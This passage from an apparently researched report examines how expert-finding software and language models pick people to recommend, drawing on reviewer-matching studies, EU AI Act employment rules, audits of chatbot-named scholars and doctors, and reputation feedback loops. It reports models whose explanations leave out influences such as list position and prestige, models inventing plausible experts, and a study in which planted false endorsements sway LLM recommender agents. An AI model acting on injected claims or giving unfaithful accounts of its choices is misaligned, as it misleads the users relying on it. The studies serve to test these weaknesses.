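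Office 365 IT Pros' *People Skills Rolling Out Within Microsoft 365* (June 2025), by a specialist who often writes about Microsoft's office software, describes both kinds of mistake. The AI listed Exchange, Microsoft's email system, among the author's skills, but left out SharePoint, Teams and Planner. It also suggested "decision making", which the author doubted. Microsoft Graph, a tool for accessing data in Microsoft 365, wasn't in the list of available skills, so the software couldn't have suggested it to anyone. This is one person's experience in the first weeks of the rollout, and Microsoft has changed the software since. But the acceptance rate that Bajaj cites wouldn't reveal omissions like these even if they were common.

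### Matching reviewers to papers

Scientific journals and conferences have a similar problem when they choose reviewers for a submitted paper. Reviewer selection is the best-measured case of expert finding, because researchers' publications are public and there are large records of who reviewed what. It is also pressing, since the biggest AI conferences now receive more than ten thousand papers each.

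*OmniReview* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assembles 202,756 review records from the publisher Frontiers and links them to the reviewers' publications. For each test paper, it compares three groups of people. The first had reviewed the paper. The second had not reviewed it, but had published substantially in a neighbouring field and at least once in the paper's own field. The third had published substantially in the neighbouring field but never in the paper's own, and counted as unqualified.

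A single publication can determine whether a person counts as qualified. An AI model sorted the publications into fields, and scholars who checked samples of its assignments judged about 78% of them relevant. Scholars also checked the candidates used in the final test, which should have removed some errors.

Each system gave every candidate a suitability score between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues measured the average score of past reviewers, which should be high, and of unqualified people, which should be low. They also tested whether each system ranked past reviewers above other qualified people, and qualified people above unqualified ones. The two ranking columns below use a measure with a maximum of 1 that weights accuracy at the top of the list most heavily.

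| Method | Past reviewers' average score | Unqualified people's average score | Past reviewers above other qualified people | Qualified above unqualified people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Asking a language model directly | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CoF, the best earlier system | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Pro-MMoE, the new system | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
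| Pro-MMoE with one summary per person | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The new system improves on CoF most clearly by giving unqualified people low scores. Its other gains are small, and Huang and colleagues ran each system only once, so some could be due to chance.

The last row matters most for workplace tools. Pro-MMoE normally uses a separate summary of each publication. When Huang and colleagues replaced these with a single summary of each person, the system gave nearly everyone a high score and became much worse at picking out past reviewers. They suggest that a single summary emphasises broad interests and hides finer differences in expertise. This fits the TREC result that searching documents first did better than pooling them into profiles. A short list of skills may therefore not be enough to distinguish between two people in the same field.

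Past assignments are weak evidence of competence. An editor may have chosen a reviewer who was available, answered emails promptly or was an old acquaintance, and overlooked a better-qualified stranger. The records also don't show whether the review was good. A system that perfectly predicted past assignments would reproduce editors' habits, including their biases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that past assignments and publications are both only proxies for suitability. They added the test of qualified people whom editors hadn't chosen partly for this reason, but that test still relies on publications. They also used each person's current publication list, so a paper that someone wrote after reviewing can count as evidence that they were suitable beforehand.

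*MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to be more specific about what a reviewer needs to know. Suppose a paper proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on a standard set of exercises. An expert on those exercises and an expert on training algorithms may both match the paper closely, but the second is better placed to judge its main claim. A single similarity score may not distinguish between them.

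In their method, a language model first writes a list of three to six kinds of expertise that the paper calls for. One or two are essential and have a weight of 5, while the others have a weight of 3 or 4. A second, smaller model learns to compare these needs with a candidate's publications and decide whether the person is suitable. A suitable reviewer should cover at least one essential item and at least one other. During training, another language model marks each assessment:

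reward = consistency × (weight of the items the assessment dealt with ÷ total weight)

Consistency is 1 if the decision follows from the evidence cited and 0 if it doesn't. If three items have weights of 5, 4 and 3, a consistent assessment that overlooks the last one receives a reward of 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. If that assessment instead calls a candidate suitable after finding no relevant publications, the reward is zero. The model can earn credit for noting that a candidate lacks some expertise, so it has no incentive to find everyone suitable.

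Yang and colleagues tested the trained model against reviewers' ratings of their own expertise on particular papers, counting 4 and 5 on a 1-to-5 scale as suitable. The model agreed with 71.6% of 610 ratings. Their figures imply that about 58% of the reviewer-paper pairs were unsuitable, so rejecting everyone would have scored 58%. Qwen3.5-Plus, a much larger model that they simply asked for a decision, scored 59% because it called almost everyone suitable. DeepSeek-V3.2, another large model, scored 69.5% when they told it to list the required expertise and look for evidence first. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking for a structured assessment, and the trained model beat DeepSeek by 13 of the 610 pairs.

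They then used the trained model's decisions to build a faster system that can search thousands of candidates. When it had to choose which of two reviewers knew more about a paper, it was right 75% of the time. An older program that matches words was right 66% of the time, and DeepSeek, which simply scored each candidate, was right about half the time, no better than chance. Stronger models have come out since, so DeepSeek's result may understate what language models can do now.

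Self-ratings measure expertise more directly than past assignments do, because they concern what a reviewer knows about a particular paper. But people's opinions of their own knowledge may reflect status more than accuracy, as in the workshops Burgman and colleagues ran. A better test would be whether the reviewers a system chose found more real errors in the papers. Linking people to documents also remains a problem, since MERIT gives equal credit to a paper's lead author and a minor contributor.

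### The law on evaluating workers

An employer that uses an expert finder to find someone who can answer a question is doing little more than searching a directory, but the law treats using the same profiles to decide promotions differently. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes among its "high-risk" uses AI systems intended to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of someone's work, to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

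The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists as high-risk a law firm's system that scores associates on their billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails, and uses the scores to allocate clients. A system that assigns work according to availability or a required licence generally isn't high-risk, and neither is one that gives feedback only to the worker. A skill that software infers from someone's emails is neither a licence nor a performance rating, but if it determined who got the best projects, it would be more like the law firm's score.

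Employers can't avoid the rules just by having a manager approve each decision. Under the Commission's guidelines, a decision counts as the system's if a person formally makes it but relies significantly on the output. The EU AI Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Employment Spotlight*, concludes that a large share of human-resources tools therefore don't qualify for the exemption. The guidelines are still a draft, however, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even the final version won't be binding.

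How the Act applies depends largely on what the maker intends the system for. Microsoft says it did not design People Skills for performance management or employment decisions, and leaves administrators to follow local data-protection law and works-council rules. Yet Bajaj's announcement lists project staffing and "informed hiring" among customers' uses of the data. Under the Act, an employer that uses a tool for a high-risk purpose its maker didn't intend can take on the maker's duties.

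Those duties include managing risks, documenting how the system works, testing its accuracy, and making human oversight possible. An employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and inform workers and their representatives before using it on them.

As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to employment systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies can use to show they comply were delayed. Most of these standards were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The new rules will cover systems already in use before the 2027 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but makers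 and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives employees the right to find out what personal data their employer holds about them and to have errors corrected. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. Marta could easily prove that a profile listed the wrong job title for her, but without a track record, she would find it much harder to prove that the profile understated her judgment about bacteria.

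## What language models do when asked to name an expert

Instead of using an expert finder, anyone can ask a chatbot who knows most about bacteria in reservoirs. Without web search, the chatbot produces a name the way it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. It has no list of candidates and no documents to score.

### Where the names come from

A language model gives each possible continuation a probability, based on patterns in the text it learned from. If that text often mentions one scientist after phrases like "a leading authority on waterborne bacteria", the scientist's name becomes a likely answer to Lena's question. Someone who rarely appears in writing is an unlikely answer, however good their judgment. The model might be more likely to name Lena herself than Marta, because Lena is the press officer and newspapers quote her whenever they report on the reservoir.

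A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks among possible names. Lowering it can make the most probable name come up even more often. Suppose three names have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, the model picks them in those proportions. At 0.5, the first name comes up 66% of the time, and at zero it comes up every time. A person whom the training text mentions somewhat more often than their rivals can therefore get nearly all the recommendations.

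Developers rarely publish their training text, so the idea that models tend to give names that appear often in it is mostly an inference, but the models' answers fit it. *One world, one opinion?* (2024) asked models in many languages to name prominent people in various professions. In every profession, one person or a small group appeared in more than two-thirds of the answers, whatever the language, model or wording. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six out of ten research papers that came out after its training data ended. The model had evidently picked up the names from drafts and press coverage that circulated earlier.

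A chatbot with web search sends a query to a search engine and writes its answer with the resulting pages in view, so it can name someone who was missing from its training text if the search engine finds a page that mentions them. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search 120 questions such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?", five times each. The models named at least one individual in about 26% of answers, ranging from 9% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38% for Grok 4.5. These figures are too low, because the detection software missed more than a third of the names.

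Answers that named somebody cited that person's own website and listing portals more often than other answers did, while the number of citations made no difference. An agent with a good website may therefore gain an advantage over a better agent without one, though the study didn't measure how good the agents were. Asking a model to search also doesn't guarantee that it will. About 7% of all answers, and 23% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, cited no page.

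### Invented experts

When no real name stands out, a model can still produce a plausible one. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list researchers' co-authors. One reply recommended checking a database, then offered five names as a "hypothetical" example and asked the user to verify them. A hurried reader could easily miss the warning and copy the names.

Models also repeat the names they invent. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes earlier reports that Claude kept using "Dr. Sarah Chen" as its example of a professional. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen 100 times out of 100. Another repeated name, Elara Voss, seems to have been unknown before language models, but at least 62 books on Amazon now use it.

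Most of these requests were for fictional characters, so the models weren't making mistakes. Repeating the same name still matters because people tend to treat agreement as evidence. If a user asked three times for an expert and got Dr. Chen each time, they might reasonably conclude Dr. Chen was well known. A chatbot with web search could also find such a name on a page that another chatbot wrote.

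### Three audits of recommended scholars

Three linked studies, all titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, measured how often models name real people and who those people are. In the first, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models, which anyone can download, to recommend physicists. They requested the most influential physicists, specialists in two subfields, people active in the 1950s or the 2000s, early-career or senior researchers, and "twins" who resembled a given person. They sent each request three times a day for a month and checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records.

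When Barolo and colleagues asked language models to name physicists, most models did well on the simpler requests, with over 80% of the names belonging to physicists in the records. The models did worse when requests added conditions. Fewer than 75% of the recommended people had been active in the requested decade, and even the best model matched the requested career stage only a little over half the time. When asked to support each name with a paper's identification number, Gemma 2 gave the same non-existent paper for every specialist in physics education. Only Gemma 2 declined to answer when asked for a physicist who was a twin of Kamala Harris.

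The models favoured senior and highly cited people, and about half of Gemma 2's recommendations were Nobel laureates. This preference is hard to fault when a user asks for the most influential physicists, but it is a clearer failure when a user asks for an early-career researcher and gets a professor. Researchers based in the United States were also overrepresented, making up 30% of the physicists in the records but more than half of the recommendations.

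Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, repeated the physics requests with 22 models and tested three things that users can change. They varied the temperature, asked for particular kinds of people in lists of 100, and turned on web search for two Gemini models. They measured the make-up of each list in two ways. Diversity is how evenly a list divides among groups, and parity is how closely it matches the population of published physicists:

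parity = 1 − ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the list − group's share of the population|

Suppose 80% of physicists are men. A list that is half women has the greatest possible diversity, but a parity of only 0.7. A list with 20% women has a parity of 1, and one with only women has a parity of 0.2.

| Change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Little: the names varied more, but the mix of people stayed the same | Usable lists, consistency, share of real people |
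| Asking for a balanced list | Diversity by gender and ethnicity | Share of real people, refusals |
| Asking for women only | Diversity by ethnicity | Share of real people, parity, refusals |
| Web search | Share of real people, slightly or not at all | Usable lists, consistency, diversity by gender and ethnicity |

The formula explains the low parity of the women-only lists, but not why fewer of the names on them belonged to real people. The models probably started guessing after they had listed the women whose names appeared often in their training data. Web search seems to keep the names real but favor people who are already prominent. None of the changes improved both accuracy and parity.

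The third study, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), sent 928,800 requests to 43 models for the names of professors in six disciplines, from biology to sociology. Each request was for one, five or ten professors, either junior or senior. The prompts were in English, Spanish or German, and each told the model that it was a doctoral student or a recruiter in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa.

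The language and the role made practically no difference to the recommendations, but the country accounted for 31% of the variation in the lists' geographic diversity and 24% of the variation in their ethnic diversity. Prompts set in Japan produced the least varied lists, with the most prominent scholars. Some of that prominence may come from database errors, because Japanese names in Latin letters are easy to confuse and one person may get credit for several people's papers.

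The models named local scholars 18 percentage points more often when the prompt was set in Japan than when it was set in Germany, and 30 points less often when it was set in Ecuador. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues count a foreign scholar as an inaccurate answer, which seems harsh because the prompt never asked for someone local. The gap still suggests that a student in Quito gets less help finding nearby experts than one in Tokyo.

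Longer lists were much less accurate. The share of people who worked in the requested field was 30 percentage points lower for lists of five than for single names, and 42 points lower for lists of ten. This is a problem because consulting several good judges is usually safer than relying on one. A user who wants five experts may have to check that each works in the right field.

The choice of model affected whether an answer was usable much more than it affected whom the answer named. Larger models and those with explicit reasoning named real people more often, so the newest models probably invent fewer names than the ones in these studies. But the larger and reasoning models were no better at representing the population of researchers.

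### Why one study found no tilt

Barolo and colleagues found that all six models named too many people with White names and too few with Asian names, the largest group in the physics records. The results for gender were weaker. The models over-represented men and, slightly, women, and under-represented people whose first names could belong to either. The imbalance was clearest in lists of the top five physicists, where four of the six models named only men.

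In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI research. The lists showed no significant preference for men, White scholars or people from developed countries. If anything, scholars from developing countries appeared slightly more often than expected.

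Much of the disagreement may come from the studies' different comparison groups. Barolo and colleagues compared the recommendations with everyone who had published in the physics journals, while Tian and colleagues compared them with 50 leading scholars per area, selected by citations and their own judgment. If, for example, women make up 25% of a field but 10% of its best-known researchers, a model that names 10% women under-represents them by the first comparison but not the second. Both studies could be right if models reproduce the make-up of a field's best-known researchers.

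The second comparison is also less sensitive, because with only 50 people in each list, even a difference of 5 women against 12 wouldn't be statistically significant. Both studies inferred ethnicity from names, which is imprecise. When Tian and colleagues checked their labels with two other methods, one agreed moderately well and the other poorly.

The results also differed between models. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose between requests from academics in richer and poorer countries. Gemma and Llama models made 73% of the choices that favoured the richer countries, whereas GPT, Gemini and Claude models made 84% of those that favoured the poorer ones. Barolo and colleagues relied mainly on Gemma and Llama models, while two of the three models Tian and colleagues tested were GPT and Claude. Bias found in one family of models may therefore be absent, or even reversed, in another.

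### Choosing among doctors

Real experts differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a model prefers one of them. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, avoided this problem by inventing the doctors. They showed models sets of five family doctors and asked which one a patient should book. They randomized each doctor's rating, fee, experience and other details, as well as the order on the page, and used names to suggest gender and ethnicity. Any consistent preference for doctors with a particular detail must therefore come from that detail.

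One study analysed about 40,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini and six small open models. The models had five doctors to choose from, so each doctor had a 20% chance of being picked on average.

| Difference between doctors | Change in chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Patient rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
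| Fifth on the list instead of first | −6.2 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 |
| Black name instead of White | +1.3 |
| University hospital instead of independent practice | +0.3 |

The last difference and the similar figure for East Asian names could easily be due to chance. Ratings mattered far more than experience. Patients can judge whether a doctor was kind and punctual more easily than whether the diagnosis was right, so a model that relies on ratings may be recommending doctors more for their service than for their medical skill.

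The direction of the demographic effects is surprising, since studies of human decisions have often found discrimination against women and minorities. Gillani and Baig suggest that developers may have overcorrected in trying to make models fair. But one of their checks casts doubt on the size of these effects. Different names from the same group should have done equally well, and they didn't. Some of the apparent preference for, say, Hispanic doctors may be a preference for particular names, perhaps because those names appeared more often in the training text.

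The models' explanations rarely mentioned some of these influences. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of explanations mentioned ratings, and 42% to 56% mentioned price. At most 0.03% mentioned gender or ethnicity, and at most 4% mentioned position on the list, although position had about a third as much influence as price. No single answer would arouse suspicion, because a shift of 2.5 points means choosing women about 21% of the time and men about 19%. The pattern shows up only over thousands of choices, so asking the chatbot to explain its choice is a poor way to find it.

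Gillani and Baig also tested four newer Claude models on 50 sets of doctors each. These models relied on ratings at least as heavily as the main group did, choosing doctors rated 4.7 around 40% of the time and those rated 3.9 almost never. Unlike the main group, they also seemed to favour East Asian names, but 50 choices per model are too few to establish that.

### The same papers with different prestige

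*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) used real papers and changed only their signs of authority. The researchers wrote 250 computer science research questions and, for each, gave eight models ten papers to choose from. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citations, and its authors' institutions and citation records. In one condition, the researchers swapped the signs of authority between prestigious and obscure papers. In another, they gave a middling paper impressive ones.

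After the swap, 39% of recommendations changed, ranging from 22% for GPT-5.4 to 63% for Llama 3.1. That figure probably overstates the influence of prestige, because the models ran on their default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so some answers would have changed on a second try anyway. Better evidence comes from which papers the models chose. The originally prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52% of the recommendations. After they lost their prestige, they received only 33%, although their titles and abstracts were the same.

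The evidence that models favor inflated prestige is weaker. They chose the artificially boosted papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance, while Qwen 2.5, a small open model, chose them 43% more often than chance.

The place of publication had the most influence, and the authors' institutions had almost none. Institutions did matter when Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini act as a journal editor and reviewer. It gave the same manuscripts lower quality scores when the author supposedly worked at Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, instead of Harvard or Stanford. The results may differ because the studies showed the models different information. Howell and colleagues gave no citation counts or place of publication, so the institution was the main sign of prestige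 available, and a model may rely on whichever sign it has.

Using such signs is sometimes reasonable. Acceptance by a demanding journal is evidence that specialists have checked a paper, and a reader who has only the abstract might sensibly consider it. Jinadu and colleagues count the models' use of prestige as bias because the user had asked which paper best addressed the question, and the models didn't always disclose that prestige had influenced the choice.

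They also tested whether instructions could reduce the effect. They told models either to consider only the technical contribution and ignore fame, institutions and citations (the mild version), or to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only by the abstract (the strong version).

| Instruction | Explanations mentioning authority | Recommendations that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
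| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction cut mentions of authority by about three-quarters but changed recommendations by less than a third, so a user who read only the explanations would greatly overestimate its effect. With the mild instruction, changed recommendations became more common in each of the three most capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The increase averaged about four percentage points and was significant only for the three together. The strong instruction reduced changes in every model, so anyone who wants a chatbot to disregard prestige should probably say so forcefully and, if possible, remove the prestige details from the prompt.

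### Planted endorsements

People who want to be recommended can add signs of authority themselves. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with research papers, products and job candidates in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* Each set of options contained one that was better than the rest by a small, known margin. The best job candidate met all three requirements, and the others met two. The best paper had been accepted with an average reviewer score above 7, while the weaker ones had scored between 5 and 6.

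The researchers then added false claims to one of the weaker options. They might claim that a paper was affiliated with Google DeepMind or had 12,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or that a chief executive had recommended a job candidate. Models including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often switched to that option, even though they could identify the best one.

The small margin was deliberate, because a capable model would ignore a false endorsement if the alternative were obviously better. An endorsement can do the most damage in close contests, which are common when a group chooses between plausible experts. Some of the switches are understandable, however. If a candidate claims on their CV to have led a team at Google, that experience is relevant if true, and the model could not check it. A person reading the same CV might make the same mistake. The remedy in such cases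 is to verify the claim, because telling the model to ignore endorsements would also make it ignore honest ones.

On the water panel, Viktor could describe himself on the utility's website as the region's leading expert on drinking water. A chatbot that searched the web might repeat this to Lena as a finding, without mentioning that Viktor wrote it.

### Testing for expertise

These audits measure whether recommended people exist, how prominent they are and which groups they belong to, but hardly any measure whether those people have good judgment. A model could name only real researchers, in perfect proportion to the population, and still pick those with the worst judgment. A list that favours prominent people may be unfair to others but no less expert than a more representative one. Prominence may predict accuracy no better than peer ratings did in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues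 ran.

The experiments with controlled details also lack a reliable measure of which option was best. Gillani and Baig's doctors were fictional, so none of them was really the best. Jinadu and colleagues had no independent judgment of which paper best answered each question. Tang and colleagues come closest because they built a better option into every set, but they relied on reviewers' scores and job requirements, which are imperfect measures of quality.

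A more direct test would use people whose accuracy is already known, such as the 90 geopolitical forecasters whose records Kurvers and colleagues analysed. Researchers could give a model each forecaster's biography and publications, hide the forecasting results, and ask it whom to trust on a particular question. They could then compare the accuracy of its choices with that of people picked at random, and with the average of the whole group. They would have to use forecasts whose results couldn't have been in the model's training data, since it might otherwise use those results to choose.

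## How a recommendation produces its own evidence

The feedback loop that can raise a recommended person's score also leaves everyone else with little chance to build a record. Most of the evidence for the system's later recommendations then comes from its early ones, so an accident at the start can determine who is treated as the expert.

### Two equally good advisers

Suppose a system chooses between two advisers, Anna and Bruno, who are each right 70% of the time. It scores them like this:

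score = (1 + right answers) ÷ (2 + questions answered)

Both advisers start with a score of one-half. The system always consults the adviser with the higher score, and stays with the current one if the scores are tied. It finds out whether the answer it received was right, but not what the other adviser would have said. It happens to ask Anna first, and she gets the question wrong. Her score drops to one-third, so the system turns to Bruno.

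The system will now recommend Anna again only if Bruno's score falls below one-third. This happens quickly if his first two answers are both wrong, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Once he has given a right answer, a switch back to Anna is much less likely, because each right answer takes two more wrong ones to cancel.

To get the exact figure, keep a count that goes up by 1 when Bruno is wrong and down by 2 when he is right. His score is below one-third once the count reaches 2. Let x be the chance that the count ever climbs one step above its present level. Either Bruno's next answer is wrong and it climbs immediately, or his next answer is right and it then has to climb three steps:

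x = 0.3 + 0.7x³

The solution is x = 0.324. The equation's other solution, x = 1, would apply only if Bruno were wrong often enough for the count to keep returning to higher levels. The chance of climbing two steps is x², or 0.105, so Anna has about a 10% chance of ever being consulted again, although she is just as good as Bruno.

Her own accuracy doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation, because nobody asks her anything. Only Bruno's matters:

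| Bruno's accuracy | Chance that the system ever returns to Anna |
|---|---|
| 85% | 2% |
| 70% | 10% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 40% | 68% |
| One-third or less | 100% |

If the two advisers are equally good, dropping one doesn't make the group's answers less accurate, but the group loses a second opinion. It loses more if the dropped adviser was the better one. Suppose the system asked Marta first, she made one of her rare mistakes, and it turned to Viktor, who is right 60% of the time. It would then have a 79% chance of staying with him for good. If it asked Viktor first, there would be a one-in-three chance that it never asked Marta, because his score might never fall below the one-half she starts with. Groups tend to turn to high-status members first, as status characteristics theory predicts, so Viktor would probably be asked first.

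This system at least checks its answers, so a very bad adviser eventually loses the position. A system that counts only how often people are consulted has no such check. Suppose each new question goes to Anna or Bruno with a probability equal to their share of past questions, and each starts with one past question. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Every split of the next 100 questions, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely. One adviser may end up with nearly all the questions, and the final numbers would look like strong evidence that people had found the better adviser.

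### What a second chance costs

The simplest safeguard is to ignore the scores occasionally. Suppose the system picks an adviser at random for one question in ten, so the lower-scoring adviser still gets about one question in twenty. Anna's record then keeps growing, and in the long run her score approaches 70%, whatever happened on the first question. The EigenTrust file-sharing simulations used a similar safeguard, sending 10% of requests to suppliers without a reputation.

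With Marta and Viktor, the loss in accuracy is small. Once the system has settled on Marta, it still sends 5% of questions to Viktor, which lowers its accuracy from 85% to 83.75%. A panel that meets twice a week would make about 1.3 extra mistakes a year. If the system settled on Viktor instead and never tried Marta, the panel would make 26 more mistakes a year than if it always followed Marta.

But random consultation works slowly when questions are rare. After one mistake, Marta would need three right answers in a row to raise her score to two-thirds and overtake Viktor, if his score has settled near 60%. At one question in twenty, she would wait about seven months for three chances. A busy forum could give her those chances in an afternoon. A small group would do better to try everyone several times before ranking them, and to save later random choices for questions where a mistake does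 little harm.

The system can often avoid any loss of accuracy by asking both advisers, acting on the answer from the one with the higher score, and checking both answers when the truth comes out. This takes more of people's time, but no question is left to the weaker adviser as an experiment. The water panel could do this with almost no extra effort by keeping the notebook that Lena never kept, as long as all five members wrote down their opinions before anyone spoke.

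### Head starts in songs and comments

Real groups have only one history, so it is hard to tell whether a leading adviser rose through merit or luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several histories at once. On their music website, often called Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

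Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who saw the counts also saw the songs listed from most to least popular, much as a recommender would show them.

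In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight of these worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more from one world to another than chance differences between independent groups could explain. Both differences were larger in the second experiment. The design can't show how much of that increase came from the counts and how much from people's tendency to choose whatever is at the top of a list, but a ranking normally influences people in both ways.

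Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see the download counts. When people could see the counts, better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A ranking based on popularity may therefore keep out the worst candidates but be a poor guide to which of several decent ones is best.

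Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they reversed the songs' popularity figures, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular, and let 12,207 participants continue from those figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the reversal didn't last for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs recovered.

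These participants could listen to a song before deciding whether they liked it. Lena can't judge Marta's microbiology that way, so quality probably does less to correct a misleading ranking of experts than it did for songs.

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) found that a one-vote head start could have a lasting effect on a comment's rating. The experiment took place on a news site where readers voted comments up or down. According to MIT News, it ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments an artificial first vote and left others alone, so any consistent difference in later ratings must have come from that vote.

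An artificial up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. With a 32% increase, a comment that 50 in 1,000 readers would otherwise have voted for would get votes from about 66. Artificial down-votes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. The effect of up-votes varied by topic. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting on a site where readers already tended to vote up.

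Readers undid unfair down-votes, but Anna never recovered from one mistake. This is probably because readers could still see the down-voted comments and judge them for themselves, while the system that dropped Anna received no more answers from her. Software that hides low-scoring people removes this chance of correction.

More recent work has found similar concentration among AI agents. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) describes communities of 100 agents choosing from 114 research papers. In the five communities with information about others' choices, the agents chose about 53 of the papers at least once, compared with about 75 in the five communities without it. Agents with this information also made fewer choices, an average of 14 each instead of 17, but this 17% drop was smaller than the 29% drop in the range of papers chosen.

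*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of systems that suggest whom to follow. It applied several such algorithms repeatedly to artificial social networks, and with four of them, followers became more unequally distributed over time. Neither study measured whether the favoured papers or people deserved the attention.

### One person's influence on a crowd

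Attention also affects what a group ends up believing, and the order in which people speak can matter a great deal. Suppose the water panel speaks in the order Viktor, Joan, Samir, Marta, Lena, and each member adds their own evidence to what every earlier speaker said, as if those speakers had all judged independently. Joan's statement already includes Viktor's evidence, so Samir counts Viktor's evidence twice. In Lena's total, Viktor's evidence counts eight times, Joan's four times, Samir's twice, and Marta's and Lena's once each. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) analyses this kind of mistake and finds that early speakers have undue influence on the eventual consensus.

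A model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot covers groups whose members keep talking. Everyone starts with an estimate, such as a bacteria count. In each round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they listen to, which may include their own:

p(t) = T p(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the list of estimates after round t, and each row of the table T contains the weights that one person gives to everybody, which add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and the estimates don't simply keep swapping back and forth, the group converges on a single number. That number is a weighted average of the first estimates. The weight on a person's first estimate is that person's influence, s, and it satisfies

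s = sT

As with scores in PageRank and EigenTrust, a person's influence depends on the influence of those who listen to them.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, showed that as such a group grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. They assume that members' first estimates are independent and right on average, but never perfectly accurate.

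The reason is easiest to see when everyone's first estimate has the same variance, or average squared error. The variance of the consensus is then that variance multiplied by the sum of everyone's squared influence. Because the influences add up to 1, this sum is at most the largest influence and at least the square of the largest influence. If the largest influence shrinks to zero as the group grows, so does the error. If it stays at one-half, for example, the consensus keeps at least a quarter of a single person's variance, however many people join.

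It takes surprisingly little attention to keep one person's influence large. In one of their examples, everyone divides their attention between their own opinion and a leader's. Let w be the weight that each follower gives the leader, and v the weight that the leader gives to all the followers together. Then

leader's influence = w ÷ (w + v)

The leader's influence depends on the share of their attention followers give him compared with the share of his he gives them. If each follower gives him half their attention and he gives them a tenth of his, his influence is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%, whether he has four followers or four million. If each follower gives him only a tenth, his influence is still 50%.

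A recommender can create such a leader without any group noticing. Language models often favour a few names, so suppose 1,000 five-person water panels ask the same chatbot for an outside expert and it names the same person every time. Each panel member divides their attention equally between four colleagues and the expert, and the expert divides hers equally among the 5,000 people who consult her. When attention is mutual and equally divided, a person's influence is their number of connections divided by the sum of everyone's connections. The expert has 5,000 connections and each panel member has five, so her influence is 5,000 ÷ 30,000, or one-sixth.

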